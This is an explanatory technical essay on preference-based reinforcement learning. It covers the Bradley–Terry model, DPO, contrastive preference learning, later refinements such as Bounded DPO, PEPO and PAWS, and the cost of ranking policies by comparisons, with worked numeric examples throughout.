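# Preference-based reinforcement learning: what is learned from pairwise human comparisons, and how many comparisons it takes

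## What it means to learn behaviour from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system from answers to the question "which of these two behaviours is better?". In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns by trial and error from a numeric reward, which a designer has to write as a formula before training starts. The preference-based version has no such formula, and a person's comparisons are the only information about what the system should do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the setting to two groups who introduced it independently in 2011. The better-known name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later. Researchers use the two names loosely, but the survey treats the later one as broader because it also covers learning from scores, corrections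 and remarks in plain language.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip without anyone writing a reward for it. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the robot and marked which was better, marked the two as equal, or declined to compare them. After 900 such questions, in less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and do it again. It is not obvious what a hand-written reward for a backflip would contain. A reward for fast rotation, for example, might produce a robot that spins and lands on its head.

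*A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why rewards are hard to write in general. First, a system may collect the reward without doing the task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera sees no dirt covers the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to guide the system towards the goal as well as define the goal, and these two purposes conflict. Third, some outcomes, such as the death of a patient in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinite penalty, which breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer picks an arbitrary large number. Fourth, when several aims compete, someone has to set a trade-off between them, though nobody knows the right one.

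A person could instead demonstrate the task, but people cannot easily demonstrate the movements of a body so unlike their own. A person could also score each clip, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. To test whether training on comparisons loses anything, they also fitted one version of their system to the true total reward of each clip. On the simulated robots, the version trained on comparisons did much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale. On Atari video games, neither version was consistently ahead. However, each comparison carries little information, at most one bit, because it is a choice between two options.

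### The decision problem

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step the system is in a *state* (for Hopper, roughly the position and speed of each joint) and takes an *action* (a set of forces at the joints). The environment then moves to a new state, with a probability that depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. A *trajectory* τ is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step also yields a number, the *reward* r(s, a), and the aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected total reward per run.

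Wirth and colleagues replace the reward in this model with a probability. For any two trajectories, ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the rater, the person comparing them, prefers τ₁. It is a probability because raters make mistakes. ρ is unknown, and the designer has only a finite list of answers. A common simplification is to assume that the rater always prefers one of the two, so that ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 − ρ(τ₂ ≻ τ₁). This excludes cases where the rater finds two trajectories impossible to compare.

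With no reward to add up, a good policy has to be defined in terms of the comparisons. For a single comparison, the survey defines it as a policy that maximises Pr_π(τ₁) − Pr_π(τ₂), the probability of the preferred trajectory minus that of the rejected one. With many comparisons, a change that satisfies one answer may violate another, and answers from a fallible rater can contradict each other. Methods usually handle this by minimising the sum of the penalties for violated answers. The penalties could be weighted, for instance to count answers about dangerous trajectories more heavily, but every method in the survey weights them equally.

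Most theoretical papers instead assume that the rater's answers come from a reward the algorithm never observes, and they judge a policy by its expected total under that reward. This makes "good policy" precise, but it relies on an assumption about how people answer.

### Comparing actions, states and trajectories

A rater can compare actions, states or whole trajectories. Comparisons of two actions in the same state make the computation simple, because the policy takes the preferred action in each state and only has to generalise to new states. But they are hard for the rater, who has to foresee everything that follows from one push of the leg rather than another. If she judges only the immediate effect, her answers do not produce a good long-run policy, because they do not weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another. Comparing states spares her from judging single actions, but she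 still has to estimate how things will go from each state, and turning her answers into a policy requires knowing which actions lead to which states. Comparing trajectories is easiest for her, because she only has to watch what happened and say which she prefers. Most research uses this form.

A person's answer applies to a whole trajectory, so the algorithm has to infer which steps led to the preference. Researchers call this the *temporal credit assignment problem*. Suppose two clips of Hopper are alike except that in one the leg bends a little earlier and the robot then lands upright. If a person prefers that clip, the answer doesn't show whether the bend or the landing was the reason. To distinguish them, the algorithm needs many answers, over clips in which early bends and good landings don't always occur together.

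Comparisons are harder to interpret when the two clips start from different states. If the robot starts upright in one clip and on its back in the other, the rater may prefer the first for its lucky start rather than for what the robot did. In a 2017 survey, Wirth and colleagues wrote that they knew of no algorithm that could handle comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. Yet the survey covers the method of Christiano and colleagues, whose clips generally did start from different states, and training still worked. One plausible reason is that their method scores individual steps, so it can credit being upright separately.

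Comparing segments of behaviour, shown as clips, is a compromise between what is convenient for raters and what is useful for the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more informative per clip but less informative per frame. With very short clips, raters spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. The team therefore chose the shortest clip length above which answering time grew in proportion to length.

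### The Bradley–Terry model

Learning from noisy answers requires some assumption about the noise. Nearly everyone uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option has a score R, and the chance of preferring one option is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\tau_1) - R(\tau_2))}}$$

For trajectories and segments, R is normally the sum of the step rewards. If one clip's rewards add up to 6 and the other's to 5, the difference is 1 and the probability that the first clip is preferred is 1/(1 + 0.37) = 0.73, so the better clip loses about one comparison in four. A difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 1/(1 + 0.018) = 0.98. In chess, a gap in Elo points translates into a chance of winning in the same way.

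Fitting scores to a set of answers means choosing the scores that make those answers most probable, which is done by minimising the sum of −log P over the answers. If the model gives the better clip a probability of 0.98 and the rater agrees, the penalty is 0.02. If the rater picks the other clip, the penalty is 4.0, so one careless click can change the scores a lot. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming that 10% of answers are random, which caps every probability at 0.95 and lowers the penalty for that click to about 2.7. They reasoned that people make occasional mistakes however obvious the right answer is, whereas under the plain formula the error rate falls towards zero as the gap between the scores grows.

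The formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) points out that comparisons therefore cannot determine the value of each action, which rules out the usual algorithms that estimate those values directly.

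The curve also flattens at its ends. Score differences of 4 and 5 give probabilities of 0.982 and 0.993, so telling them apart would take a great many answers. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, allow increasing curves other than the logistic, including the straight line (x + 1)/2 for trajectories whose total scores lie between 0 and 1.

Comparisons from a rater who never errs can rank policies in the wrong order, as an example from Xu and colleagues shows. One policy earns 1 in a tenth of its runs and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.1, while another earns 0.01 every time. A perfect rater prefers the first policy's trajectory only 10% of the time, although that policy earns ten times as much on average. If the answers instead follow the Bradley–Terry model with the same scores, the first policy wins 73% of the comparisons in which it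 earned 1 and just under half of the rest. It then wins 52% overall, which gives the correct order. The noise carries information about *how much* better one trajectory is. But the order is wrong again if every score is multiplied by 100, because the first policy then wins only about a third of the time.

Many experiments replace the person with a *simulated rater*, a program that answers according to a known reward. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes a common design. The program multiplies the score difference by a number β before applying the formula, so its answers are random at β = 0 and almost always correct when β is large. It can also flip a fixed share of its answers to imitate careless mistakes.

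### What to learn from the answers

Wirth and colleagues sort the methods by what they learn from the comparisons. Some learn the policy itself, and others learn a *preference model*, which predicts which of two options the rater prefers without scoring either alone. The largest group, eleven of the fifteen entries in their overview, learn a function that gives behaviour a numeric score, then look for a policy that scores well. The survey calls this a utility function, and newer work calls it a *reward model*. The function doesn't have to match any scores the rater has in mind, as long as the policy that is best under it is also best by her preferences.

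A fourth approach, which the survey groups with policy learning, is to compare whole policies and rank them. It belongs in a separate category because each comparison counts only towards the two policies that produced the pair, whereas the other methods can reuse old comparisons when they evaluate something new. Reward models have dominated since 2017, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, though learning a policy directly has had a revival in the training of language models.

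### Three budgets, and how to measure success

Whatever a method learns, it uses comparisons, runs in the environment and computation. Xu and colleagues count comparisons separately from steps in the environment because comparisons come from human workers and often cost more, though the difference can be small. For their 2017 Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that a day's training on a rented machine cost about $25, while 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, for roughly five hours of work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing the number of comparisons further was already worth little, which is fair for raters at that wage but doubtful for experts.

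A method can often ask the rater fewer questions if it runs the policy more, and vice versa. Some of the methods that Wirth and colleagues review fully train a policy on the current estimate of the rater's preferences before asking the next question. This reduces the number of questions but wastes runs, because the early estimates are poor. Other methods waste questions by asking about every trajectory they generate. Computation can also be a limit. Wu and Sun note that several algorithms with good learning guarantees are intractable to run, even on problems with few states and actions.

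Success has two common measures. A policy is *near-optimal* if its expected true score V(π) is within a stated margin ε of the best achievable score V\*, that is, if V\* − V(π) ≤ ε. Theorems promise such a policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small allowance for bad luck. *Regret* adds up the shortfall over the whole course of learning. Wu and Sun's version runs two policies in each of T rounds, to produce a pair for comparison, and charges for both:

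$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( 2V^* - V(\pi_t^0) - V(\pi_t^1) \right)$$

If the best possible score is 10 and the two policies tried in a round are worth 6 and 8, the round adds 4 + 2 = 6 to the regret, whether or not the rater is asked to compare them. A method can therefore end with a near-optimal policy and still have high regret if it tried many bad behaviours while learning. Trying bad behaviours is harmless in a simulator but may harm patients on a hospital ward.

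It also matters where the compared behaviour comes from. The pairs can come from a fixed source (*offline* collection) or from the policy as it changes during training (*online* collection). Christiano and colleagues tested the difference by collecting all their comparisons at the start of training. On the video game Pong, the resulting system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical rallies. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips, and the policy then moved into behaviour that those clips did not show. The clips lacked *coverage*, which is the extent to which the compared behaviour includes what a good policy would do.

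Online collection also allows *active querying*, which means choosing pairs so that each answer is informative. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the answers, generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked about those on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random. Wu and Sun use a rule backed by a proof. Their algorithm draws reward functions at random from a distribution around its current estimate, and asks the rater to compare two trajectories only if the reward gap between them differs, on average, by more than a threshold from one draw to another. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, collect trajectory pairs in batches, which lets several raters work at once, and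 use the statistical theory of experimental design to choose which pairs to ask about.

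## Learning the policy directly from comparisons

The argument for learning the policy directly is that only the policy will be used. Learning a reward model first requires two stages of training, and the reward model's mistakes pass into the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, call this "a complex and often unstable procedure". For a language model, it means training several large networks and generating text from the current policy throughout training. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, object that two-stage methods are based on a mistaken view of what raters judge and add a "vast, unnecessary computational expense". Wirth and colleagues add that it is unclear how a reward model's errors on the comparisons relate to the final policy's errors, because the policy's results also depend on how the environment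 responds to its actions.

A direct method also gives up two advantages of a separate reward model. As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, developers can test the reward model on its own and use its scores to keep training the policy on behaviour that no rater has seen.

### A probability for every policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) describes an early direct method. The policy has a fixed form and a modest number of adjustable parameters, θ. For balancing a pole on a cart, for example, θ consists of 12 numbers that determine how likely each push is in each state. The method uses Bayes' rule to work out which values of θ fit the rater's answers.

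The method begins with a *prior*, a probability for each θ before the rater has answered any questions. Each parameter follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2, which makes policies with very large parameters improbable. The rater then sees two short trajectories that start from the same state and says which she prefers. The model assumes she has a target policy in mind and prefers whichever trajectory looks more like what that policy would do.

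To turn "looks more like" into a formula, Wilson and colleagues measure the distance between two trajectories by adding up, step by step, how far apart their states and actions are:

$$f(\tau, \tau') = \sum_{t} \left( \lVert s_t - s'_t \rVert + \lVert a_t - a'_t \rVert \right)$$

Let d(τ, θ) be the average distance between τ and the trajectories that policy θ produces from the same starting state. If θ were the rater's target, she would prefer τ₁ with probability

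$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left( \frac{d(\tau_2, \theta) - d(\tau_1, \theta)}{\sigma_r} \right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model, and σᵣ sets how often she errs on close comparisons. The experiments use σᵣ = 1.

Suppose one candidate policy produces trajectories at an average distance of 2 from the preferred trajectory and 3 from the rejected one. Under this policy, the rater's answer has probability Φ(1) = 0.84. Under a second candidate with the distances reversed, it has probability 0.16. If the two candidates were equally probable before the answer, the first is now about five times as probable as the second. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities for every answer gives the *posterior*, the probability of each θ after all the answers.

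The posterior has no simple formula, so Wilson and colleagues draw samples from it with Hybrid Monte Carlo. This method takes a random walk through the parameter space, following the slope of the posterior towards more probable regions. Estimating the slope requires simulating trajectories from the candidate policy, so the method needs a simulator that can start from any state. The algorithm returns the most probable θ among its samples.

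The algorithm also uses the samples to choose which pairs to show the rater. Under *query by disagreement*, it picks a starting state, draws two policies from the posterior and runs both. It shows the pair to the rater only if the trajectories differ, on average, by more than a threshold of about 1.64, the distance gap at which Φ reaches 0.95. This spares her from judging near-identical clips. Under *expected belief change*, the algorithm generates a batch of candidate pairs and calculates how much each possible answer would change the posterior. It weights these changes by the probability of each answer and asks about the pair with the largest expected change. This takes roughly ten times as much computation as query by disagreement.

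Wilson and colleagues compared the method with random questioning on four standard simulated tasks, and it helped a lot in two of them. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change did as well as more than 500 random ones. Random policies in this task often behave almost identically, so most random pairs carry little information. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot in pole balancing. It made little difference in Acrobot, a two-link robot that swings up into a handstand, because 25 random questions were enough. It also helped little in bicycle balancing, where the algorithm showed only clips that started near upright and bad policies were easy to tell from good ones.

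These counts are a best case because the rater was a program that had access to a good target policy and answered using the same distance formula that the learner assumed. If a person judged by anything else, that formula would not fit their answers, and the experiments did not test how many more comparisons the learner would then need.

The distance also limits the method. Wirth and colleagues note that a meaningful distance is hard to define in many domains and requires a lot of knowledge about the task. The formula above adds differences in position to differences in angle as if they had the same units. Two perfect backflips by Hopper are far apart at almost every step if one starts slightly later, while a flip in which the robot lands on its head may stay close to a perfect one until the last moments. A meaningful distance is even harder to define for text, since two answers with the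 same meaning may share hardly any words. Sampling from the posterior would also be much harder for a language model, which has billions of parameters, than for the bicycle policy, which had 100 and was the largest of the four.

### Direct preference optimisation

Wilson and colleagues need a distance because they judge a policy by the trajectories it happens to produce. The alternative is to calculate how probable the policy makes the behaviour the rater saw. This is easy for a language model, which generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) uses this probability.

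Rafailov and colleagues start from the same goal as the two-stage methods. Let x be a prompt, y a response and r(x, y) the unknown reward behind the rater's answers. The *reference policy* π_ref is the model before training on comparisons, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference:

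$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x, y)] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. This setup treats the whole response as one action, so there is no environment to explore.

This problem has an exact solution:

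$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) e^{r(x, y)/β} over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why it is the solution, substitute it into the objective, which becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). Only the last term depends on π, and it is smallest when π = π_r. The best policy therefore takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, the odds between them change by a factor of e ≈ 2.7 when β = 1, and by e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 when β = 0.1.

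Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. But it can be turned round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels. What remains is a formula for the rater's answer that contains no reward and no sum over responses. Fitting it to the comparisons in the usual way, with y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, gives the DPO loss:

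$$L = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model.

Writing the reward in terms of the policy doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Two rewards that differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt predict the same answers and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of such rewards has a member of the form β log(π/π_ref). In this sense, the policy is itself a reward model. DPO removes the separate reward network and the reinforcement learning, but like the two-stage method, it assumes that a hidden reward explains the rater's answers through the Bradley–Terry formula. If that assumption is wrong, both methods are wrong in the same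 way.

To see what one update does, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, Short, Long and Odd, which the reference policy produces with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The rater sees Short and Long and chooses Short. Take β = 0.1, a common setting.

Training starts from the reference policy, so both log-ratios are 0, the predicted probability of the rater's answer is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. The update raises log π(Short) and lowers log π(Long). Its strength is β times the current policy's predicted probability of the opposite answer, here 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score and a probability proportional to e raised to that score. A step of size 10 then adds 0.5 to Short's score and subtracts 0.5 from Long's. The new probabilities are 0.37 for Short, 0.41 for Long and 0.22 for Odd. The predicted probability of the rater's answer has risen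 only to 0.525, so the next step on this pair is nearly as strong.

The strength of the update depends on how badly the current policy orders the pair. If β times the log-ratio is 4 higher for the rejected response, the update's weight is 0.98, and if it is 4 higher for the chosen one, the weight is 0.02. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make a language model degenerate. Even with the weighting, the loss on a pair that no other answer contradicts keeps falling, without reaching a minimum, as the chosen response's log-ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. β limits how far the policy moves when answers conflict, as they do when a noisy rater judges each pair many times. It has much less effect when each pair gets only one answer, which is the usual case.

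In practice, developers sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, ask people once which response in each pair they prefer, and train on that fixed set of comparisons. When the responses in a public dataset came from another model, Rafailov and colleagues first train a reference policy to imitate the chosen responses, to bring it closer to the data. They report that DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning with a reward model on language models of up to 6 billion parameters.

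### Contrastive preference learning

The cancellation in DPO requires that both responses answer the same prompt and that each response be a single choice. Neither condition holds for a robot, because two clips of Hopper can start in different states, and what happens in each depends on the physics as well as the policy.

Hejna and colleagues extend the idea to control by changing the assumption about what raters judge. Let V\*(s) be the total reward that the best policy can expect from state s, and Q\*(s, a) the total if the system first takes action a and then acts as well as possible. The difference A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s) is the *advantage* of the action, which shows how much it costs compared with acting optimally. *Contrastive preference learning* assumes that the rater's answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with each clip's summed advantages in place of its summed rewards.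 In other words, she prefers the clip with less regret. (This is the regret of one clip, not of a whole course of training.)

Hejna and colleagues illustrate the difference with a task that gives a reward only at the goal. Two clips both stop short of it, one moving towards the goal and the other away. Their rewards are equal, so the usual model predicts that the rater picks at random. The clip that moves towards the goal has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it. Regret also gives a robot no credit for starting upright, because each action is measured against the best that was possible from the same state. These examples don't establish how well the regret assumption fits real raters.

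To get from advantages to a policy, Hejna and colleagues use *maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus for keeping the choice of action random. A parameter α sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then no longer takes one action every time. Its probabilities follow the advantages exactly:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{A^*(s, a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s, a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

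(V\* and Q\* now include the bonus.) Replacing each advantage by α log π gives a prediction of the rater's answer in terms of the policy alone:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{S(\tau_1)}}{e^{S(\tau_1)} + e^{S(\tau_2)}}, \qquad S(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

where γ is a discount factor that counts later steps slightly less. Training minimises −log P over the answers. It needs only the recorded states and actions, and the probability that the current policy gives to each of those actions.

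Suppose α = γ = 1. If the policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.2. If it gives those in the rejected clip 0.5 and 0.1, their product is 0.05. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is then 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. Training raises it by making the actions in the preferred clip more probable relative to those in the rejected clip. If a penalty for leaving a reference policy replaces the randomness bonus, DPO is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both start from the same state.

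Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited answers from a rater who judges by regret, the method recovers the best policy. They also prove that, with any amount of data, the learned policy is optimal for *some* reward function. This second result is weaker than it sounds, because any policy that gives every action nonzero probability is optimal for the reward α log π(a | s) under the same bonus. The result therefore rules out incoherent advantages but not bad policies.

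Contrastive preference learning was tested on six simulated manipulation tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, such as pressing a button or opening a drawer. The clips, each 64 steps long, came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a simulated rater compared them by regret. One dataset had 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, with each clip used once. Another had only 2,500 clips but included a comparison for every possible pair, about 3.1 million in total. The method did better with the second dataset, even though its clips covered less of the task. When learning from images, it trained in 10 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method with a separate reward model, and used less than a quarter as many parameters.

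A program can easily answer three million comparisons, but even the fewer than 30,000 well-chosen ones that a perfectly consistent rater would have needed to rank 2,500 clips would take a person many days. The method seems to need many comparisons per clip, and when people can't supply them, they have to come from another source. When Hejna and colleagues tested the method with real people's answers, they had only 100 or 500 per dataset, so they first trained a model to predict which of two clips the person would prefer, then used it to label many more pairs. This worked reasonably well on most of the datasets, but the predictor is an intermediate model with its own errors, and avoiding such models was the main argument for learning the policy directly.

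*Contrastive preference learning* also ignores which policy produced each clip. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) adds this information. It trains the policy to be closer to the one that produced the preferred clip and further from the one that produced the rejected clip. When old data doesn't record which policy produced each clip, it assumes that the clip came from a policy that always takes the recorded actions.

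### Behaviour that no comparison covers

In the worked example, the probability of Odd rose from 0.20 to 0.22, though the rater never saw it. The DPO loss contains only the chosen and rejected responses, so it doesn't settle where the rest of the probability goes. Consider two policies that training might reach from the same starting point:

| Policy | Short (chosen) | Long (rejected) | Odd (never compared) | DPO loss |
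|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly Short | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Mostly Odd | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

Both policies make Short ten times as probable as Long, so they have the same loss. But one nearly always gives the response the rater preferred, while the other nearly always gives a response that nobody has judged. A two-stage method has some protection against this because it generates responses during training and applies the penalty for departing from the reference policy to those responses. DPO generates nothing during training, so the penalty acts only through the compared pairs.

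This happens in real language models too. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) found that DPO often fails to raise the probability of chosen responses, and can lower the probability of both responses in a pair while raising that of responses outside the data. They attribute this to the logarithm in the loss. When the rejected response is already improbable, a small further cut in its probability changes the loss a great deal, so training mostly lowers that probability. A fall in the chosen response's probability need not do harm if equally good responses gain it, but the comparisons don't ensure that they do.

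Contrastive preference learning has the same weakness, as Hejna and colleagues acknowledge. Combinations of state and action usually far outnumber comparisons, so many policies fit the answers equally well, and some of them favour actions that appear in no clip. To break ties in favour of behaviour that occurs in the data, they multiply the rejected clip's sum S(τ₂) by a number λ between 0 and 1. Suppose one policy gives the preferred and rejected clips sums of −1 and −2, and another gives them −5 and −6. The gap is 1 in both cases, so the original loss is the same. With λ = 0.5, the gap becomes −1 + 1 = 0 for the first policy, which makes the recorded actions more probable, and −5 + 3 = −2 for the second, which now has the higher loss.

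A common fix for DPO adds a second term to the loss that rewards the model for imitating the chosen response. Cho and colleagues show that the result depends heavily on the weight of this term. If it is too small, the original problem remains, and at a commonly used setting the imitation term pulls on the chosen response at least ten times as hard as the comparison does. Their own method, Bounded DPO, instead replaces π(y_l | x) in the loss with a mixture of the current and reference policies:

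$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda \, \pi(y_l \mid x) + (1 - \lambda) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

The mixture can't fall below (1 − λ) times the reference probability, so beyond a point, lowering the rejected response's probability gains nothing. In the table above, with λ = 0.5, the mixture for Long is 0.345 under the policy that mostly gives Short and 0.305 under the one that mostly gives Odd. The ratio of Short to the mixture is then 7.8 times its starting value under the first policy and 0.98 times under the second, so moving probability to Odd is now slightly worse than not training. Cho and colleagues prove that if every step lowers the loss, the chosen response keeps at least (1 − λ) times its reference probability. With λ = 0.5, the probability could still halve, and the proof covers only a dataset with a single pair.

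Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, handle limited data by training several policies and being cautious about responses on which they disagree. They trace over-optimization to treating an estimated reward as exact, which favours a response that looks slightly better on very little evidence over one that is well supported. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each, with a loss that estimates reward gaps cautiously. It then corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale, takes the lowest one for each response, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

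Suppose three policies give a well-covered response probabilities of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.32, and a poorly covered one 0.50, 0.05 and 0.20. The averages, 0.32 and 0.25, are close. The minimums are 0.30 and 0.05, so the combined policy is six times as likely to produce the well-covered response. Rescaling the minimums to sum to one over all possible responses is impossible for text, but the system can draw a response from one of the policies and keep it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's own probability. Leaving the correction aside, if the first policy is used, the poorly covered response is kept one time in ten when drawn, and the well-covered one is always kept. If the policies agree on very little, the system may have to draw many times before it keeps a response.

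For problems with a finite list of prompts and responses, Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO's comparisons need only cover the policy one hopes to match. The guarantee for plain DPO requires comparisons that cover every policy it might produce. Some earlier methods had guarantees similar to PEPO's but required knowing how the compared responses were generated, which developers often can't find out when the responses come from another company's model. PEPO also did better than DPO on language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters, but the proof doesn't extend to such models. Networks that start from the same reference policy may also share an error, which taking the minimum won't remove.

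Another option is to improve the data's coverage. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the solutions DPO can reach, and how quickly it reaches them, depend on the range and quality of the responses in the data. Good responses give a stronger training signal when they appear more often, which is a reason to collect new comparisons from the policy as it improves. Doing so requires more human answers and repeated text generation, which DPO was designed to avoid.

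Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) argue in *PAWS* that methods that learn only a policy struggle when comparisons are few, because they have no separate model to capture how the steps of a task depend on one another. PAWS first learns an advantage function from the comparisons, then trains the policy to imitate whole recorded clips, with a weight that grows exponentially with each clip's total advantage. Because the policy imitates only recorded actions, the training never directly rewards an action that is missing from the data. PAWS outperformed established alternatives on simulated robot tasks, where a program with access to the true reward or value answered the comparisons. Like DPO, it avoids full reinforcement learning, but it brings back a learned model between the rater's answers and the policy.

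## Ranking whole policies by comparing them

The methods above all rely on an assumption that connects an answer about two trajectories to the policy. Wilson and colleagues use a distance between trajectories, and DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model. A cruder approach runs two policies many times, shows the rater one run of each at a time, and counts her answers. If she usually prefers the first policy's runs, the first policy is better. This requires no score, distance or model of how she decides. It also works for policies of any form, because the algorithm never has to calculate the probability that a policy will take an action.

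Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, use this as their definition of a better policy. If τ is a run of policy π and τ′ a run of policy π′, then π is better when

$$\Pr(\tau \succ \tau') > \Pr(\tau' \succ \tau)$$

When the rater cannot choose between two runs, each policy gets half a win. This definition is most attractive when numerical rewards are hardest to justify. For example, a doctor comparing two courses of cancer treatment only has to say that the patient who lived did better, without assigning a numerical reward to the other patient's death.

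Win rates and average scores can rank policies differently. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a perfect rater usually prefers the policy with the lower average score. Choosing that policy is a mistake if her preferences come from a hidden reward whose size matters. But if she can only rank outcomes as better or worse, there is no average score by which to judge the choice.

### The cost of comparing every pair

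*Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an observed win rate is likely to be from the true one. After n independent comparisons, the chance that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). To tell an observed win rate of 60% from an even 50% with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.1 and the chance of error to 0.05:

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 0.1^2} = \frac{3.69}{0.02} \approx 185$$

The number depends on the square of the gap, so close contests are very expensive:

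| Observed win rate | Comparisons needed to rule out 50% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12 |
| 80% | 21 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 60% | 185 |
| 55% | 738 |
| 51% | 18,445 |

Even these figures are slightly optimistic, because a policy whose true win rate is 60% will win less than 60% of the comparisons in about half of such tests, and those tests will be inconclusive.

Ten policies make 45 pairs, so testing every pair with 185 comparisons takes 8,325 comparisons. At the Atari raters' pace of about 1,000 answers an hour, that would take over eight hours, and longer if raters watch whole runs instead of short clips. If each of the 45 tests has a 5% chance of error, there is also a fair chance that at least one is wrong. Keeping the chance of any error across all the tests to 5% requires 375 comparisons per pair, or about 16,900 in all.

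### Dueling bandits

Most of those comparisons are unnecessary if the aim is only to find the best policy, because many of them establish which of two bad policies is worse. *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) studies how to avoid this. In an ordinary bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks one of K options and observes its reward. In a *dueling bandit* problem, it picks two options and learns only which one won. The paper's example is a company's internal search engine with K built-in ways of ranking results. The engine mixes the results of two of them on one page, and the user's clicks show which she prefers. The options can also be policies.

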